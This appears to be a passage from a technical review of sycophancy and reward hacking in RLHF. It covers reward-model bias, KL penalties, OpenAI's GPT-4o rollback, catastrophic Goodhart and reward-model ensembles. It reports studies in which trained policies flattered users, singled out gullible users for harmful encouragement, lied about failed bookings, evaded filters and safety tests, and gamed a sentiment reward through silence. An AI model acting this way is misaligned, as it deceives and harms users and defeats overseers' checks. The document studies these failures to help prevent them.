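The same preference appears in ordinary training data. Sharma and colleagues had GPT-4 label 15,000 pairs of replies from Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons for 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy, and estimated how much each feature affected the raters' choices. No feature changed a reply's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points, but matching the user's views was consistently among the most influential. Truthfulness also raised a reply's chances.

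### What optimisation did to each kind of sycophancy

Sharma and colleagues optimised against the Claude 2 reward model and measured three kinds of sycophancy. Feedback sycophancy is judging an argument more favourably when the user claims to like it. Answer sycophancy is changing a factual answer to fit the user's guess. Mimicry is repeating a user's error, for example by analysing a John Donne poem as Sylvia Plath's.

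Best-of-*n* sampling with up to 32 replies reduced answer sycophancy and mimicry. The reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2 used the same reward model but increased feedback sycophancy and mimicry. The two experiments started from different models and used different prompts, and the researchers did not establish which difference mattered. Sycophancy was also present before reinforcement learning began, so earlier training must have contributed.

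The reward model chose less sycophantic replies when the researchers added a request for truthful answers to the start of the conversation it was scoring, so it could do better than its ordinary scores suggest. They also used best-of-4,096 sampling on a model instructed to be sycophantic. Truthful replies were usually available, but on the hardest misconceptions, about 75% of the replies the reward model chose were still sycophantic, compared with about 25% for an ideal judge that always preferred truthful ones.

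### When optimisation amplifies agreement

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) shows when optimisation makes agreement with a false claim more common. As described earlier, the best policy under a KL penalty weights each reply by exp(score / β). Agreement therefore becomes more common if the reference model's agreeable replies have a higher average weight than its corrections, and less common if they have a lower one.

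When β is large, optimisation favours the group of replies with the higher average score. When β is small, a few very high scores can outweigh all the others. Suppose the reference model agrees with a false claim 20% of the time, and its corrections all score 0. Of its agreeable replies, 90% are clumsy and score −1, and 10% are charming and score 3. The agreeable replies average −0.6, so the reward model seems to favour honesty. With β at 10, the best policy agrees 19% of the time, slightly less than the reference model. With β at 1, it agrees 37% of the time, and with β at 0.5, 91%. A developer who tried only mild optimisation, with a large β, would conclude that this reward model discourages flattery.

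Shapira and colleagues tested how often public reward models favour agreement, using factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a right one. For each question, they generated 64 replies that gave in to the user and 64 that did not, and scored them with the reward models. The replies that gave in had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the questions. As *n* grew, best-of-*n* made agreement more common on those questions and less common on the rest. The same reward model can therefore encourage or discourage agreement depending on the question, which may help to explain the mixed results for Claude 2.

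Shapira and colleagues also conjecture that the bias is worse when users rate replies to their own messages, because an independent rater may not share the user's misconception. If they are right, thumbs-up data from users should favour agreement more than comparisons by hired raters do.

### Do people really prefer to be agreed with?

Most early measurements of sycophancy didn't separate agreeing with a user who is right, which isn't sycophancy, from agreeing with one who is wrong. Meta researchers separated them in *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026). They used a language model to judge whether each user's claim was valid and how much each reply agreed with it, in three human preference datasets. The table shows how often people preferred the reply that agreed more with the user, minus how often they preferred the one that agreed less,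 in percentage points.

| Collection | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

The preference for agreement is mostly harmless in Anthropic's data, where it is much stronger when the user is right, but in Chatbot Arena it is strongest when the user is wrong and agreement does harm. Arena's voters rate answers to their own questions, which fits the conjecture of Shapira and colleagues, although the datasets differ in many other ways. Community Alignment, which recruited annotators across five countries to study differences in values, shows little preference for agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that annotators do not generally want flattery, but add that a reward model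 trained mostly on valid claims could still learn to reward agreement in general.

The instructions given to AI judges can introduce the same bias. The researchers asked Claude Opus to write grading criteria for values such as supportiveness. The criteria for "social harmony" rewarded replies that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". The researchers then trained a 3-billion-parameter model with 20 values chosen because they seemed likely to encourage sycophancy. Emphasising a value led to inappropriate agreement in 39.9% of test replies on average, compared with 36.9% when the criteria favoured its opposite. The gap is small, but it grew throughout training, from 0.3 percentage points at step 10 to 3 at step 1,000. With 20 values picked at random, the effect went in both directions.

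### Agreement that nobody rewarded

Sycophancy can appear before preference training, which does not always increase it. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 versions of open models from different stages of training. Even base models, which have no training as assistants, gave weight to an answer suggested in the question, and more weight if it came from a professor. They mostly kept a correct answer when the user objected, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right". Every version trained as an assistant gave way more often than its base model when the two were equally confident in the answer.

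The models already had this habit after learning to imitate example replies, before any preference training. Preference training then reduced it in the Tülu 3 models but increased it in OLMo 2. Earlier studies disagreed about whether sycophancy comes from pretraining or from human feedback, and Yao and colleagues suggest that many of them were measuring different behaviours.

Preference training can increase sycophancy even when the training data does not reward pleasing users. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026), OLMo 3 abandoned correct answers under pressure 12% of the time before DPO and 32% after it. Of about 260,000 training comparisons, only 11 involved a user correcting a fact, and none of those showed sycophancy. But in nearly half of the comparisons, the preferred reply came from a large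 model and the rejected one from a small model, and the large model was 22.5 times as likely as the small one to give in to users. DPO seems to have made OLMo 3 resemble the large model in this respect too, even though the replies looked neutral.

The rate was 35% when Blank and colleagues trained on that part of the data alone, and it fell to 0.6% when they swapped the preferred and rejected replies. Searching the training data for flattering replies would not have revealed this problem.

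### Finding the users who can be manipulated

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied what happens when some users reward harmful replies. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a model with safety training, and had it talk to users simulated by other language models. The simulated users rated its replies, and the researchers marked the best-rated conversations as thumbs-up and the worst as thumbs-down. They then trained the model to make the first kind more likely and the second less likely, and repeated the process with new conversations from the updated model.

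They used four settings:

| Setting | What earned good ratings | What the policy learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style chat | Supporting a wish to do something harmful, such as taking drugs | To encourage the user and leave out the dangers |
| Booking a ticket | Not mentioning that the booking system had failed | To claim success, or talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice on a risky choice | The user making the harmful choice, which always went well | To steer the user towards it |
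| Political questions | Agreement | To endorse even extreme views |

In the therapy and political settings, the policy told users what they wanted to hear. In the other two settings, it went further by misleading the user with a failed booking and influencing the choice of an undecided user who sought advice. These behaviours appeared within a few rounds of training, and similar ones appeared in Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters.

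In the therapy setting, the researchers also tested a more realistic population in which most users disliked harmful encouragement. Each conversation began with a description of the user's character. Even when only 2% of users rewarded harmful replies, the policy learned to identify them from this description, which did not have to mention that they were gullible. It then gave them harmful encouragement and everyone else appropriate advice.

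A simple calculation shows why a small minority of users is enough for training to produce flattery. Suppose a reply earns 1 point if the user likes it and −1 if not. If 2% of users dislike good advice, a policy that always gives it averages 0.96 points. A policy that gives good advice to the 98% and encouragement to the 2% averages 1. The average rises by only 0.04, but in conversations with the 2% the reward rises from −1 to 1, and training adjusts the replies in those conversations. In the Reddit experiment described earlier, a policy that had no information to distinguish between users became more lenient with everyone.

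### Which safeguards failed

Williams and colleagues first tried mixing ordinary safety examples into each round of training. Even when these made up 75% of the data, the policy in the therapy setting was hardly less harmful. But it scored better on standard safety tests, so this safeguard could have given developers false confidence.

They also had GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but none of the four versions they tried worked best in every setting. In the booking setting, the filter stopped the policy from learning to lie about successful bookings. Instead, the policy learned to discourage the user from booking, for example by raising doubts about the weather at the destination, and the filter often missed this. Filtering could also fail when the harm was obvious, because borderline conversations that passed the filter were sometimes enough to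 teach harmful behaviour.

Tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed no change after training, even when every simulated user rewarded harm. When only 2% of users did, the trained model scored the same as the original. General tests rarely include the cues that trigger the harmful behaviour. Reading the model's written reasoning didn't help much either, because the model almost always presented the harmful reply as good for the user.

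### What simulated users can establish

These experiments show that if some users reward harm and the policy can recognise them, simple training will teach it to exploit them, even when it starts from a model with safety training. They don't measure how many real users give such ratings, because the researchers wrote that behaviour into the simulation. Williams and colleagues concede that the advice setting is unrealistic, since harmful choices in it always turn out well for the user. The conversations were also only one or two exchanges long. Training on up to ten exchanges was unstable and did not produce noticeably more harm.

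A trial with real people would be hard to justify because it would require releasing a series of increasingly harmful chatbots to vulnerable users. Williams and colleagues instead cite a study by Wen and colleagues, in which reinforcement learning made models better at misleading paid human evaluators about factual and programming answers. Paid evaluators are in one way harder to exploit than users, because the models usually have no information about them as individuals.

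The weight the simulations deserve depends mostly on whether some real users reward harmful validation. If 2% is enough, a small minority would suffice. But the simulated ratings were perfectly consistent with each user's type, whereas real ratings are sparse and erratic, so a policy trained on real ratings might need more data or a larger minority to learn the same behaviour.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

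OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. The rollback took about a day.

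OpenAI published two explanations. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on 29 April, it blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) followed on 2 May and was more detailed and more cautious about the cause.

The second account reports that OpenAI's update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and more recent training data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately. Offline tests, which use fixed sets of prompts, generally looked good, and so did an A/B test, in which a small share of users received the new version. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but their concerns were mainly about tone and style. No test before release measured sycophancy specifically. OpenAI followed the favourable test results over the testers' impressions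 and released the update.

OpenAI's "early assessment" was that the changes "may have played a part". It believed that together they had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that the thumbs ratings had probably amplified the shift. Neither post reports the obvious test, which would be to remove the thumbs reward and retrain the model. OpenAI's evidence therefore does not prove that training on thumbs-up ratings makes chatbots sycophantic, although the incident is often cited as proof.

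OpenAI also reported that users' saved memories had made sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. A later experiment suggests that information about the user can have this effect in many models. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues placed a short profile of an invented user before a message from that user, inappropriate agreement rose in all 14 models they tested, by an average of 7 percentage points. The increases ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini.

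In the first post, OpenAI promised to give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction, to adjust its training and instructions, and to let more users test models before release. In the second, it added tests for sycophancy and said it would block a release over issues such as deception or personality, even if the A/B results were good. It also planned to give hands-on testing more influence and to announce even subtle updates. OpenAI did not promise in either post to stop using thumbs ratings as a reward.

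### Why the A/B test missed it

OpenAI's A/B tests compared versions by thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use, all of which depend on whether users like the model. The update had trained the model partly to be liked, so it was likely to do well in these tests whether its replies had become more useful or just more flattering.

In a hypothetical set of conversations where the user is mistaken, 60% of users approve of a correction and 75% approve of agreement. The old version agrees with the mistake 20% of the time, so its approval rate is 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 75% = 63%. The new version agrees 60% of the time, so its approval rate is 0.4 × 60% + 0.6 × 75% = 69%. The A/B test shows a gain of six points, but the share of users who receive a correction has halved from 80% to 40%. Testing ten times as many users would only measure the six-point gain more precisely.

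An A/B test can still catch a different failure, where a reward model wrongly predicts that users will like a reply, because the test records their real reactions. But it can't check whether users' approval tracks true quality. Meta's test of its heart-trained chatbot confirmed that users gave more hearts, but Han and colleagues had to examine the replies to find the needless goodbyes.

Average approval also hides harm to small groups. In the calculation where 2% of users were susceptible, the policy that exploited them had the higher average rating. To find this harm, a developer would have to read the conversations of the users whose ratings rose most and judge the replies by some standard other than the ratings.

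An approval-based test would eventually detect over-optimisation if users grew tired of flattery or discovered that the advice was bad. But that may happen only after the test has ended, or never, if users don't find out. Earlier detection requires a measure that flattery cannot raise, such as the share of mistakes that testers deliberately include and the chatbot corrects.

### What user ratings have shown since

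Anthropic has since studied what users of its own chatbot approve of. In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma, McCain and colleagues used an automated classifier to look for conversations that might distort users' beliefs or lead them to hand over personal judgements and decisions. The most common severe risk, that of distorted beliefs, occurred in fewer than one in a thousand of the 1.5 million conversations.

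The researchers then examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk of any of these harms received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average, as did those in which users appeared to have adopted false beliefs. The share was well below average when users had acted on the chatbot's advice against their own values, for example by sending a message it had drafted. These users often regretted what they had done. This suggests that ratings can reflect harm once users notice it, but users who have come to believe something false have no reason to complain about it.

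These findings are correlations, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful reply. They still make the simulations' main assumption more believable, since some real users evidently approve of conversations that may be bad for them.

A reward model trained on broader judgements was less biased than the raw ratings, but it did not solve the problem. Sharma, McCain and colleagues wrote 360 prompts to tempt Claude Sonnet 4.5 into taking over a user's judgement, then used a reward model trained for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness to choose among up to 32 replies. The share of chosen replies that took over the user's judgement changed little as the number of options grew. Meta's team for chatbot characters went further and, as described earlier, ruled out using predicted user reactions as direct rewards.

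## Does keeping the model close to its starting point help?

Most developers who train a chatbot against a reward model also add a KL penalty for drifting from the reference model. The penalty usually keeps the replies readable, but it protects much less well against bad replies that the reference model already gives occasionally. In theory, it can fail completely if the reward model makes rare but enormous errors.

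### The policy that the penalty aims at

The exp(score / β) rule for the best policy under a KL penalty, used several times already, takes only a few lines to derive. For a single user message, let *r*(*y*) be the proxy score of reply *y*, with π, π_ref and β as before. The objective is the sum, over all possible replies, of

π(*y*) × [*r*(*y*) − β ln(π(*y*) / π_ref(*y*))]

Since *r*(*y*) is the same as β ln exp(*r*(*y*) / β), the score can move inside the logarithm, which turns each term into

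−β π(*y*) × ln[π(*y*) / (π_ref(*y*) exp(*r*(*y*) / β))]

Now let *Z* be the sum of π_ref(*y*) exp(*r*(*y*) / β) over all replies, and define a new policy

π\*(*y*) = π_ref(*y*) exp(*r*(*y*) / β) / *Z*

Dividing by *Z* makes the probabilities add up to one. In terms of π\*, the whole objective is

β ln *Z* − β KL(π ‖ π\*)

The first part is the same for every policy. KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two policies are identical, so the best policy is π\*.

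Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) point out in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that this formula has the form of Bayes' rule, which multiplies the prior probability of each possibility by how well it fits the evidence, then rescales the results. The reference model is the prior, exp(score / β) is the fit to the evidence, and π\* is the updated belief. In their example, the score is the logarithm of the probability that a text is inoffensive. When β is 1, π\* is exactly the reference model's distribution over texts, given that the text is inoffensive.

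Suppose the reference model gives a blunt reply 90% of the time and a gentle one 10%, and a classifier puts the chance of being inoffensive at 50% for the blunt reply and 90% for the gentle one. With β at 1, π\* weights each reply by the product of its two probabilities, 0.45 for the blunt reply and 0.09 for the gentle one, so it gives the blunt reply 83% of the time. Halving β squares the classifier's probabilities, as if a second, independent classifier had produced the same ones, and the blunt reply falls to 74%. With β at 0.1, the formula counts the one classifier's estimates ten times. That would be reasonable if ten independent classifiers had agreed, but with a single reward model it also counts that model's mistakes ten times.

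Without any penalty, the best policy always gives the single highest-scoring reply. Korbak and colleagues stress that this would happen even if the reward model captured people's preferences perfectly, so developers also need the penalty to preserve variety. They concede that the Bayesian view gives little help in choosing β.

### What happens when the limit is loosened

Ramamurthy and colleagues (2022), in *Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing?*, trained a small version of GPT-2, with 117 million parameters, on a simple emotional target. The model continued unfinished film reviews, and a sentiment classifier rewarded it for sounding positive. The training software raised the penalty weight β slightly when the measured divergence was above a chosen limit and lowered it when the divergence was below. The researchers tried three limits and also trained without the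 penalty, with five runs of each.

The table shows the averages for PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. Perplexity measures how poorly a language model predicts a text, so unnatural writing tends to have higher perplexity.

| Limit on divergence | Sentiment (0 to 1) | Perplexity | Word pairs used only once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.489 | 32.2 | 47,620 |
| 0.02 | 0.546 | 33.1 | 48,380 |
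| 0.05 | 0.594 | 33.8 | 46,336 |
| 0.1 | 0.602 | 33.8 | 45,158 |
| None | 0.838 | 41.9 | 31,181 |

Weakening the penalty for moving away from the starting model made the text more positive but less fluent, and most of the loss of fluency came from removing the penalty entirely. Without the penalty, the policy praised the film whatever the review had said so far. For example, it continued a sober discussion of an Ingmar Bergman film by repeating "I highly recommend these movies!" Removing the penalty also raised human raters' average score for sentiment from 3.58 to 4.36 and lowered their average score for coherence from 3.46 to 3.16. The raters agreed only weakly with one another, so the loss of coherence is less certain than the gain in sentiment.

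The penalty's usefulness also depends on the quality of the reference model. On two other tasks, writing a sentence from a list of words and describing a table, the reference model performed badly, and the penalty pulled the policy towards repeating parts of its input. Ramamurthy and colleagues reduced the problem by first training the reference model on good examples.

None of these tasks is a conversation, though the MIT chatbots fit the pattern, since a KL penalty kept their replies intelligible without making them better than the reference model's. A mild hack in fluent language hardly registers as divergence at all. At Meta, the version trained most heavily for hearts said "bye" in 2.8% of its replies, compared with 0.72% for the baseline. Measured from that baseline, the change in frequency alone requires a divergence of only

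0.028 × ln(0.028 / 0.0072) + 0.972 × ln(0.972 / 0.9928) = 0.017 nats

With β at 0.1, the penalty would be less than 0.002 points. A penalty strong enough to prevent the extra goodbyes would probably also have prevented most useful changes.

### The teacher that learned to say nothing

Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) show in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* that a policy can do something much stranger while staying within a modest distance of its starting model. They simulated a conversation between a teacher and a student, using Mixtral, an open language model without chat training, to write the student's lines. The policy wrote the teacher's lines by adjusting Mixtral's probabilities, so Mixtral was also the reference model. A sentiment classifier scored each student reply from 0 to 1, and the policy received that score as its reward. The conversation ended after 256 tokens.

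The researchers first tried the usual fixed penalty for divergence on each token, but could not find a workable setting. Either the policy found a strategy whose reward far outweighed the penalty, or the penalty was so large that the policy learned nothing. They therefore built a policy with a fixed divergence budget for the whole conversation. They ran three experiments with a budget of 20 nats and four with a budget of 10, and discarded one of the four because its policy earned much less reward than the others.

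The 20-nat policy learned to say nothing, though one might expect such a teacher to become gushing or endlessly encouraging. The student then said nothing either, and the classifier scored each empty reply as neutral, at 0.5. Because the rewards were summed over the conversation and empty turns take hardly any space, a long run of neutral replies produced a high total. The policy also switched from double to single line spacing to fit in more turns. The 10-nat policy could not change as completely, but it used nearly all of its budget moving in the same direction.

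Cohen and colleagues had GPT-3.5 compare the teachers in pairs of transcripts. The percentages show how often it chose the less optimised teacher.

| Comparison | Better | More complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| Mixtral against the 20-nat policy | 88.7% | 96.0% |
| Mixtral against the 10-nat policy | 84.7% | 71.0% |
| 10-nat policy against the 20-nat policy | 82.3% | 85.7% |

GPT-3.5 is a weak judge by current standards, but the transcripts leave little doubt, because not replying is a poor response to a student who says "I didn't want to bother you".

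### Why total divergence matters

The 20-nat limit averages only 0.08 nats per token over 256 tokens, but the policy used most of it in the first few turns, when empty turns were still improbable. After several empty turns, Mixtral itself predicted more of them, so the policy could continue with almost no further divergence.

A budget of 10 nats is enough to make a behaviour certain if the reference model shows it in one conversation out of 22,000, because ln 22,000 is about 10. This holds for conversations of any length. When the researchers doubled the length to 512 tokens and kept the total budget the same, the average divergence per token halved, but the 10-nat policy gave empty responses about as often as before, and the 20-nat policy gave them more often.

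A per-token limit is therefore looser than it looks, because the total divergence it allows grows with the length of the conversation. The limit in the film-review experiment, 0.1 nats per token, would allow about 5 nats over a 48-token continuation but 26 nats over a conversation as long as the silent teacher's. Cohen and colleagues advise developers to consider the total divergence.

### What an imitator cannot rule out

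Probably fewer than one real teacher in 22,000 would answer a student with repeated silence. Mixtral gave silence too much probability because it only imitates people, and an imitator has to allow for behaviour it has never seen but can't rule out. Cohen and colleagues prove a theorem about how much room an idealised imitator leaves for such behaviour.

The imitator assigns a weight to every computer program that might describe how people behave, halving the weight for each extra bit of length. Each program has a twin that behaves identically until some event that has never happened before, and from then on pursues reward. No past data can distinguish the two. The twin is somewhat longer, because it must specify the event, the reward and how much reward to aim for. If that takes 20 extra bits, the twin has about a millionth of the original's weight.

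Every program has such a twin, so the imitator must give reward-seeking behaviour a probability of about one in a million once the event occurs. A policy can then switch to that behaviour and add at most ln(2²⁰), or 13.9 nats, to its KL divergence from the imitator, however long the behaviour continues. This increase does not depend on how well the people in the training data behaved. More data helps only by making simple new events rarer, and the theorem's companion result shows that this happens extremely slowly.

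The theorem concerns an imitator that no computer could run, and the experiment supports only part of the argument. Mixtral gave silence, a simple behaviour that people would hardly ever show, enough probability for reward training to exploit it. But the theorem also relies on reward-maximising policies being simple to describe, and the experiment did not test this, since silence would be simple whether or not it earned reward. Developers also usually start reward training from a model that has already learned to hold conversations. Such a model would probably give silence a much lower probability, so the same budget might not have been enough for training to exploit it.

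The proposed remedy is a more cautious reference model, which would give each action the lowest probability assigned by any model of human behaviour that remains plausible. If three plausible models give silence a probability of 1%, 0.1% and zero, the reference model gives it zero, and no policy with a finite divergence from the reference model could choose silence. These minimum probabilities usually add up to less than one, and the remainder would be the probability that the chatbot asks a person for help. Nobody yet knows how to build such a model at a useful scale. Cohen and colleagues mention a group of models as a possible approximation, but are reluctant to rely on it where a mistake could be catastrophic.

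### Rare replies with enormous scores

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, raise a different objection, which would apply even if the reference model imitated people perfectly. Suppose the reference model gives a certain worthless reply once in a million times, and the reward model wrongly scores it at 10,000. If the policy gives that reply 1% of the time and otherwise behaves as before, the divergence is

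0.01 × ln(0.01 / 0.000001) + 0.99 × ln(0.99 / 0.999999) = 0.08 nats

The average reward rises by 0.01 × 10,000, or 100 points, while the penalty with β at 0.1 is 0.008 points. The other 99% of replies are no better than before.

Whether a policy can always gain a large reward with little divergence depends on how quickly large scores become rare. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding a value *t* shrinks more slowly than any exponential, as happens with financial returns. If a policy raises the probability of scoring above *t* to 100/*t*, its average score rises by at least about 100 points, and the divergence is roughly (100/*t*) × ln(1/*P*), where *P* is the original probability of scoring above *t*. If *P* is 1/*t*³, the divergence is about 0.22 nats at a threshold of 10,000 and 0.003 nats at a million, so the policy can get the same increase with ever smaller divergence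 by raising the threshold. If *P* shrinks exponentially, as e⁻ᵗ, the divergence stays near 100 nats wherever the threshold is.

Kwa and colleagues prove the general result that if the proxy scores of the reference model's replies are heavy-tailed, some policy has an arbitrarily high average reward and an arbitrarily small divergence from the reference model. If true quality is light-tailed, a policy that diverges so little cannot be much better than the reference model, so nearly all of the extra reward comes from errors. They call this catastrophic Goodhart. They also prove that if the errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit, then loosening the penalty on divergence makes true quality rise without limit.

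The first theorem shows only that such policies exist, and training might never find them. The researchers expect divergence to grow with reward more often than to vanish. The danger is greater if developers cap the divergence. Once a policy reaches the cap, it can still increase its reward by making its rare hacks more extreme, and may make its ordinary replies worse to do so.

### Do real reward models make such errors?

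Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, a Pythia-based model with 1.4 billion parameters and Starling, which has 7 billion. Starling's scores for 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model roughly followed a normal distribution, which is light-tailed. Its scores for random strings of tokens were harder to classify.

Random samples contain few extreme cases, so the researchers also searched for high-scoring strings with a method designed to break safety training. The best string they found scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33, but was extremely improbable. A policy that used it 1% of the time would have a divergence of 13.35 nats and gain less than 0.03 points. Picking the best of 1.7 million replies has the same divergence by the best-of-*n* formula, but would gain far more.

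These results make catastrophic Goodhart unlikely for those two models, although the search covered only a tiny fraction of possible strings. Yet Gao and colleagues repeatedly measured over-optimisation, which should not occur if errors are light-tailed and independent of quality. The most likely explanation is that the errors are not independent of quality. Kwa and colleagues give an example of how light-tailed errors can then make quality fall. In their example, the reward model is right on average at every level of quality, but its scores are noisy for middling replies and exact for very good and very bad ones. The highest scores then go to middling replies whose errors happened to raise their scores, and selecting harder for score brings average quality back to where it started.

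A developer can rule out catastrophic Goodhart by capping the score. With a cap of 5, the worthless reply in the example would add only 0.05 points to the average. But capping is a problem when true value is heavy-tailed. A trading program with capped rewards, for example, would receive the same penalty for a large loss as for a ruinous one. Capping also doesn't help with the silent teacher, whose reward for each reply never exceeded 1.

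### Other ways to hold the policy back

Early stopping leaves the objective unchanged and ends training when an independent measure of quality starts to fall. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, a KL penalty had much the same effect. Early stopping lets developers decide when to stop based on quality instead of divergence, but they need a measure that the policy isn't exploiting. They also have to choose a single stopping point for all kinds of conversation.

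Another approach trains the policy to imitate good replies while it learns from comparisons. *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* (Liu, Lu et al., 2024) adds an imitation loss to DPO because comparisons alone don't determine how much probability unrated replies get. If the only comparison is one in which reply A beat reply B, DPO can leave half of the probability on an unrated reply C. The added loss rewards the policy for giving A, which moves all of the probability there. Adjusting DPO's coefficient β cannot do this, because β changes how strongly each comparison pushes the policy but not the direction of the push.

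Liu, Lu and colleagues prove that their method is equivalent to training against a pessimistic reward model, which fits the comparisons but scores the policy's replies as low as it can. The guarantee is strong only where the comparisons cover the kinds of replies a good policy would give. They report better results than DPO on two standard chat benchmarks. But if raters chose the winning replies for their length or flattery, imitating those replies will preserve that bias.

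Developers can also replace KL divergence with a measure that charges more for making rare replies common. The chi-squared divergence takes each reply's change in probability, squares it, divides by the reference probability, and adds up the results. Moving a reply from one in a million to 1% gives

(0.01)² / 0.000001 = 100

compared with 0.08 for KL. A chi-squared limit also restricts the reward directly. The average score can rise by no more than √(chi-squared) × σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the reference model's scores. If every other reply in the example scores zero, σ is 10, and a chi-squared limit of 1 would hold the gain to 10 points instead of 100. The guarantee disappears if the tail is so heavy that σ is infinite. Total variation distance, which simply adds up the changes in probability, errs in the other direction by charging the same for rare and common replies. Cohen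 and colleagues prove that, under a limit of this kind, the only actions that become more probable are the reward-maximising ones, even if the reference model is perfectly trustworthy.

A stricter rule caps how many times more probable any reply can become. The online discussion of *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty* recommends such a cap for heavy-tailed errors, because it still allows true quality to improve. Best-of-*n* has a built-in cap, since it makes a reply at most *n* times as probable. Best-of-16 would raise the probability of the worthless reply to at most 16 in a million and the average reward by at most 0.16 points. A cap of 1,000 on whole conversations would keep a one-in-22,000 silence below 5%. But a cap on each token is much weaker, because doubling the probability of ten tokens in a row makes the sequence 1,024 times as probable. No cap of this kind stops a hack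 that is already common in the reference model's replies. If the reference model gives a farewell 10% of the time, a policy can make it a certainty by making it 10 times as probable.

Support constraints forbid some choices and let the policy choose freely among the rest. Ramamurthy and colleagues tried one that limited the policy to the most probable tokens, which together made up about 90% of the probability. It worked well alongside a KL penalty. Without the penalty, sentiment rose to 0.858 and perplexity to 41.4, almost the same as with no constraint. The list of permitted tokens came from a recent copy of the policy, so it drifted along with the policy. A list based on the fixed reference model would not drift, but it would still permit any hack made of ordinary words.

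Recent methods control how strongly to favour high-scoring replies when the chatbot responds, without retraining the policy. Soft best-of-*n* draws *n* replies and picks one at random, with probabilities proportional to exp(score / β). This approximates the KL-optimal policy more closely as *n* grows. HedgeTune sets the strength of selection by checking a small sample against a trusted standard. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino, 2026) extends this by also adjusting the weight given to the reference model's own probabilities.

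They tested the idea on multiple-choice science questions with pictures, pairing a model that was right 63.4% of the time with an artificial reward model whose accuracy they could vary. They used 200 questions with known answers to set the weights. As the reward model got worse, the method relied on it less, and accuracy fell back towards that of the model alone. When the reward model was right less than about 40% of the time, the method gave it a negative weight, treating its recommendation of an answer as evidence against that answer.

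The method combined the judgements of four language models on school mathematics problems. Accuracy rose from 43.7% to 62.8% when the weakest model wrote the answers, compared with 59.4% for the best version of ordinary best-of-*n*. The method did no better than best-of-*n* when the strongest model wrote them. The researchers did not test conversations, which have no answer key. A developer would need trustworthy human ratings for the calibration sample, and if the raters preferred flattery, the method would tune the chatbot to flatter.

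## Can a better reward model prevent it?

A KL penalty limits how closely the policy follows the reward model, but it doesn't correct the reward model's mistakes. Other remedies are meant to correct them, while still training the policy to raise a single score.

### Several reward models instead of one

Reward models trained on the same comparisons can make different mistakes on unfamiliar replies. To take advantage of this, developers train an ensemble of several reward models, score each reply with all of them, and combine the scores into one. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste et al.) compares three ways of combining them: the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus a penalty for disagreement. The penalty is the variance of the scores multiplied by a coefficient λ.

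Suppose a chatbot can send either a useful answer or a needless goodbye, three reward models score both, and λ is 0.5.

| Reply | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Mean | Minimum | Mean − 0.5 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Useful answer | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.00 | 0.8 | 0.99 |
| Goodbye, overrated by model 1 | 3.4 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 1.20 | 0.0 | −0.01 |
| Goodbye, overrated by all three | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.50 | 1.4 | 1.50 |

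When only the first model overrates the goodbye, its extreme score raises the mean enough for the goodbye to win, while the minimum and the variance penalty both still select the useful answer. When all three models overrate the goodbye, every rule selects it. The minimum and the variance penalty also wrongly mark down an unusually good reply when only some of the models score it highly.

Developers have to put scores from different reward models on a common scale before combining them. The Bradley–Terry formula depends only on the difference between two replies' scores, so one model could score every reply to a given message 10 points higher than another model does and still predict the same choices. Taking the minimum would then never use the higher-scoring model. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) solve this by adding a small penalty during training that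 pulls the two scores in each comparison towards a sum of zero.

Coste and colleagues tested ensembles of five small reward models against a 7-billion-parameter gold model. The five differed only in their random seed, which set the starting values of the scoring layer and the order of the training data. In some runs the researchers flipped a quarter of the labels, because human raters often disagree at about that rate. With best-of-*n* sampling from up to 12,500 replies, ensembles raised the final gold score over that of a single reward model by up to about 30% when the labels were clean and about 75% when they were noisy. The two cautious rules showed no over-optimisation, but the mean did when the labels were noisy.

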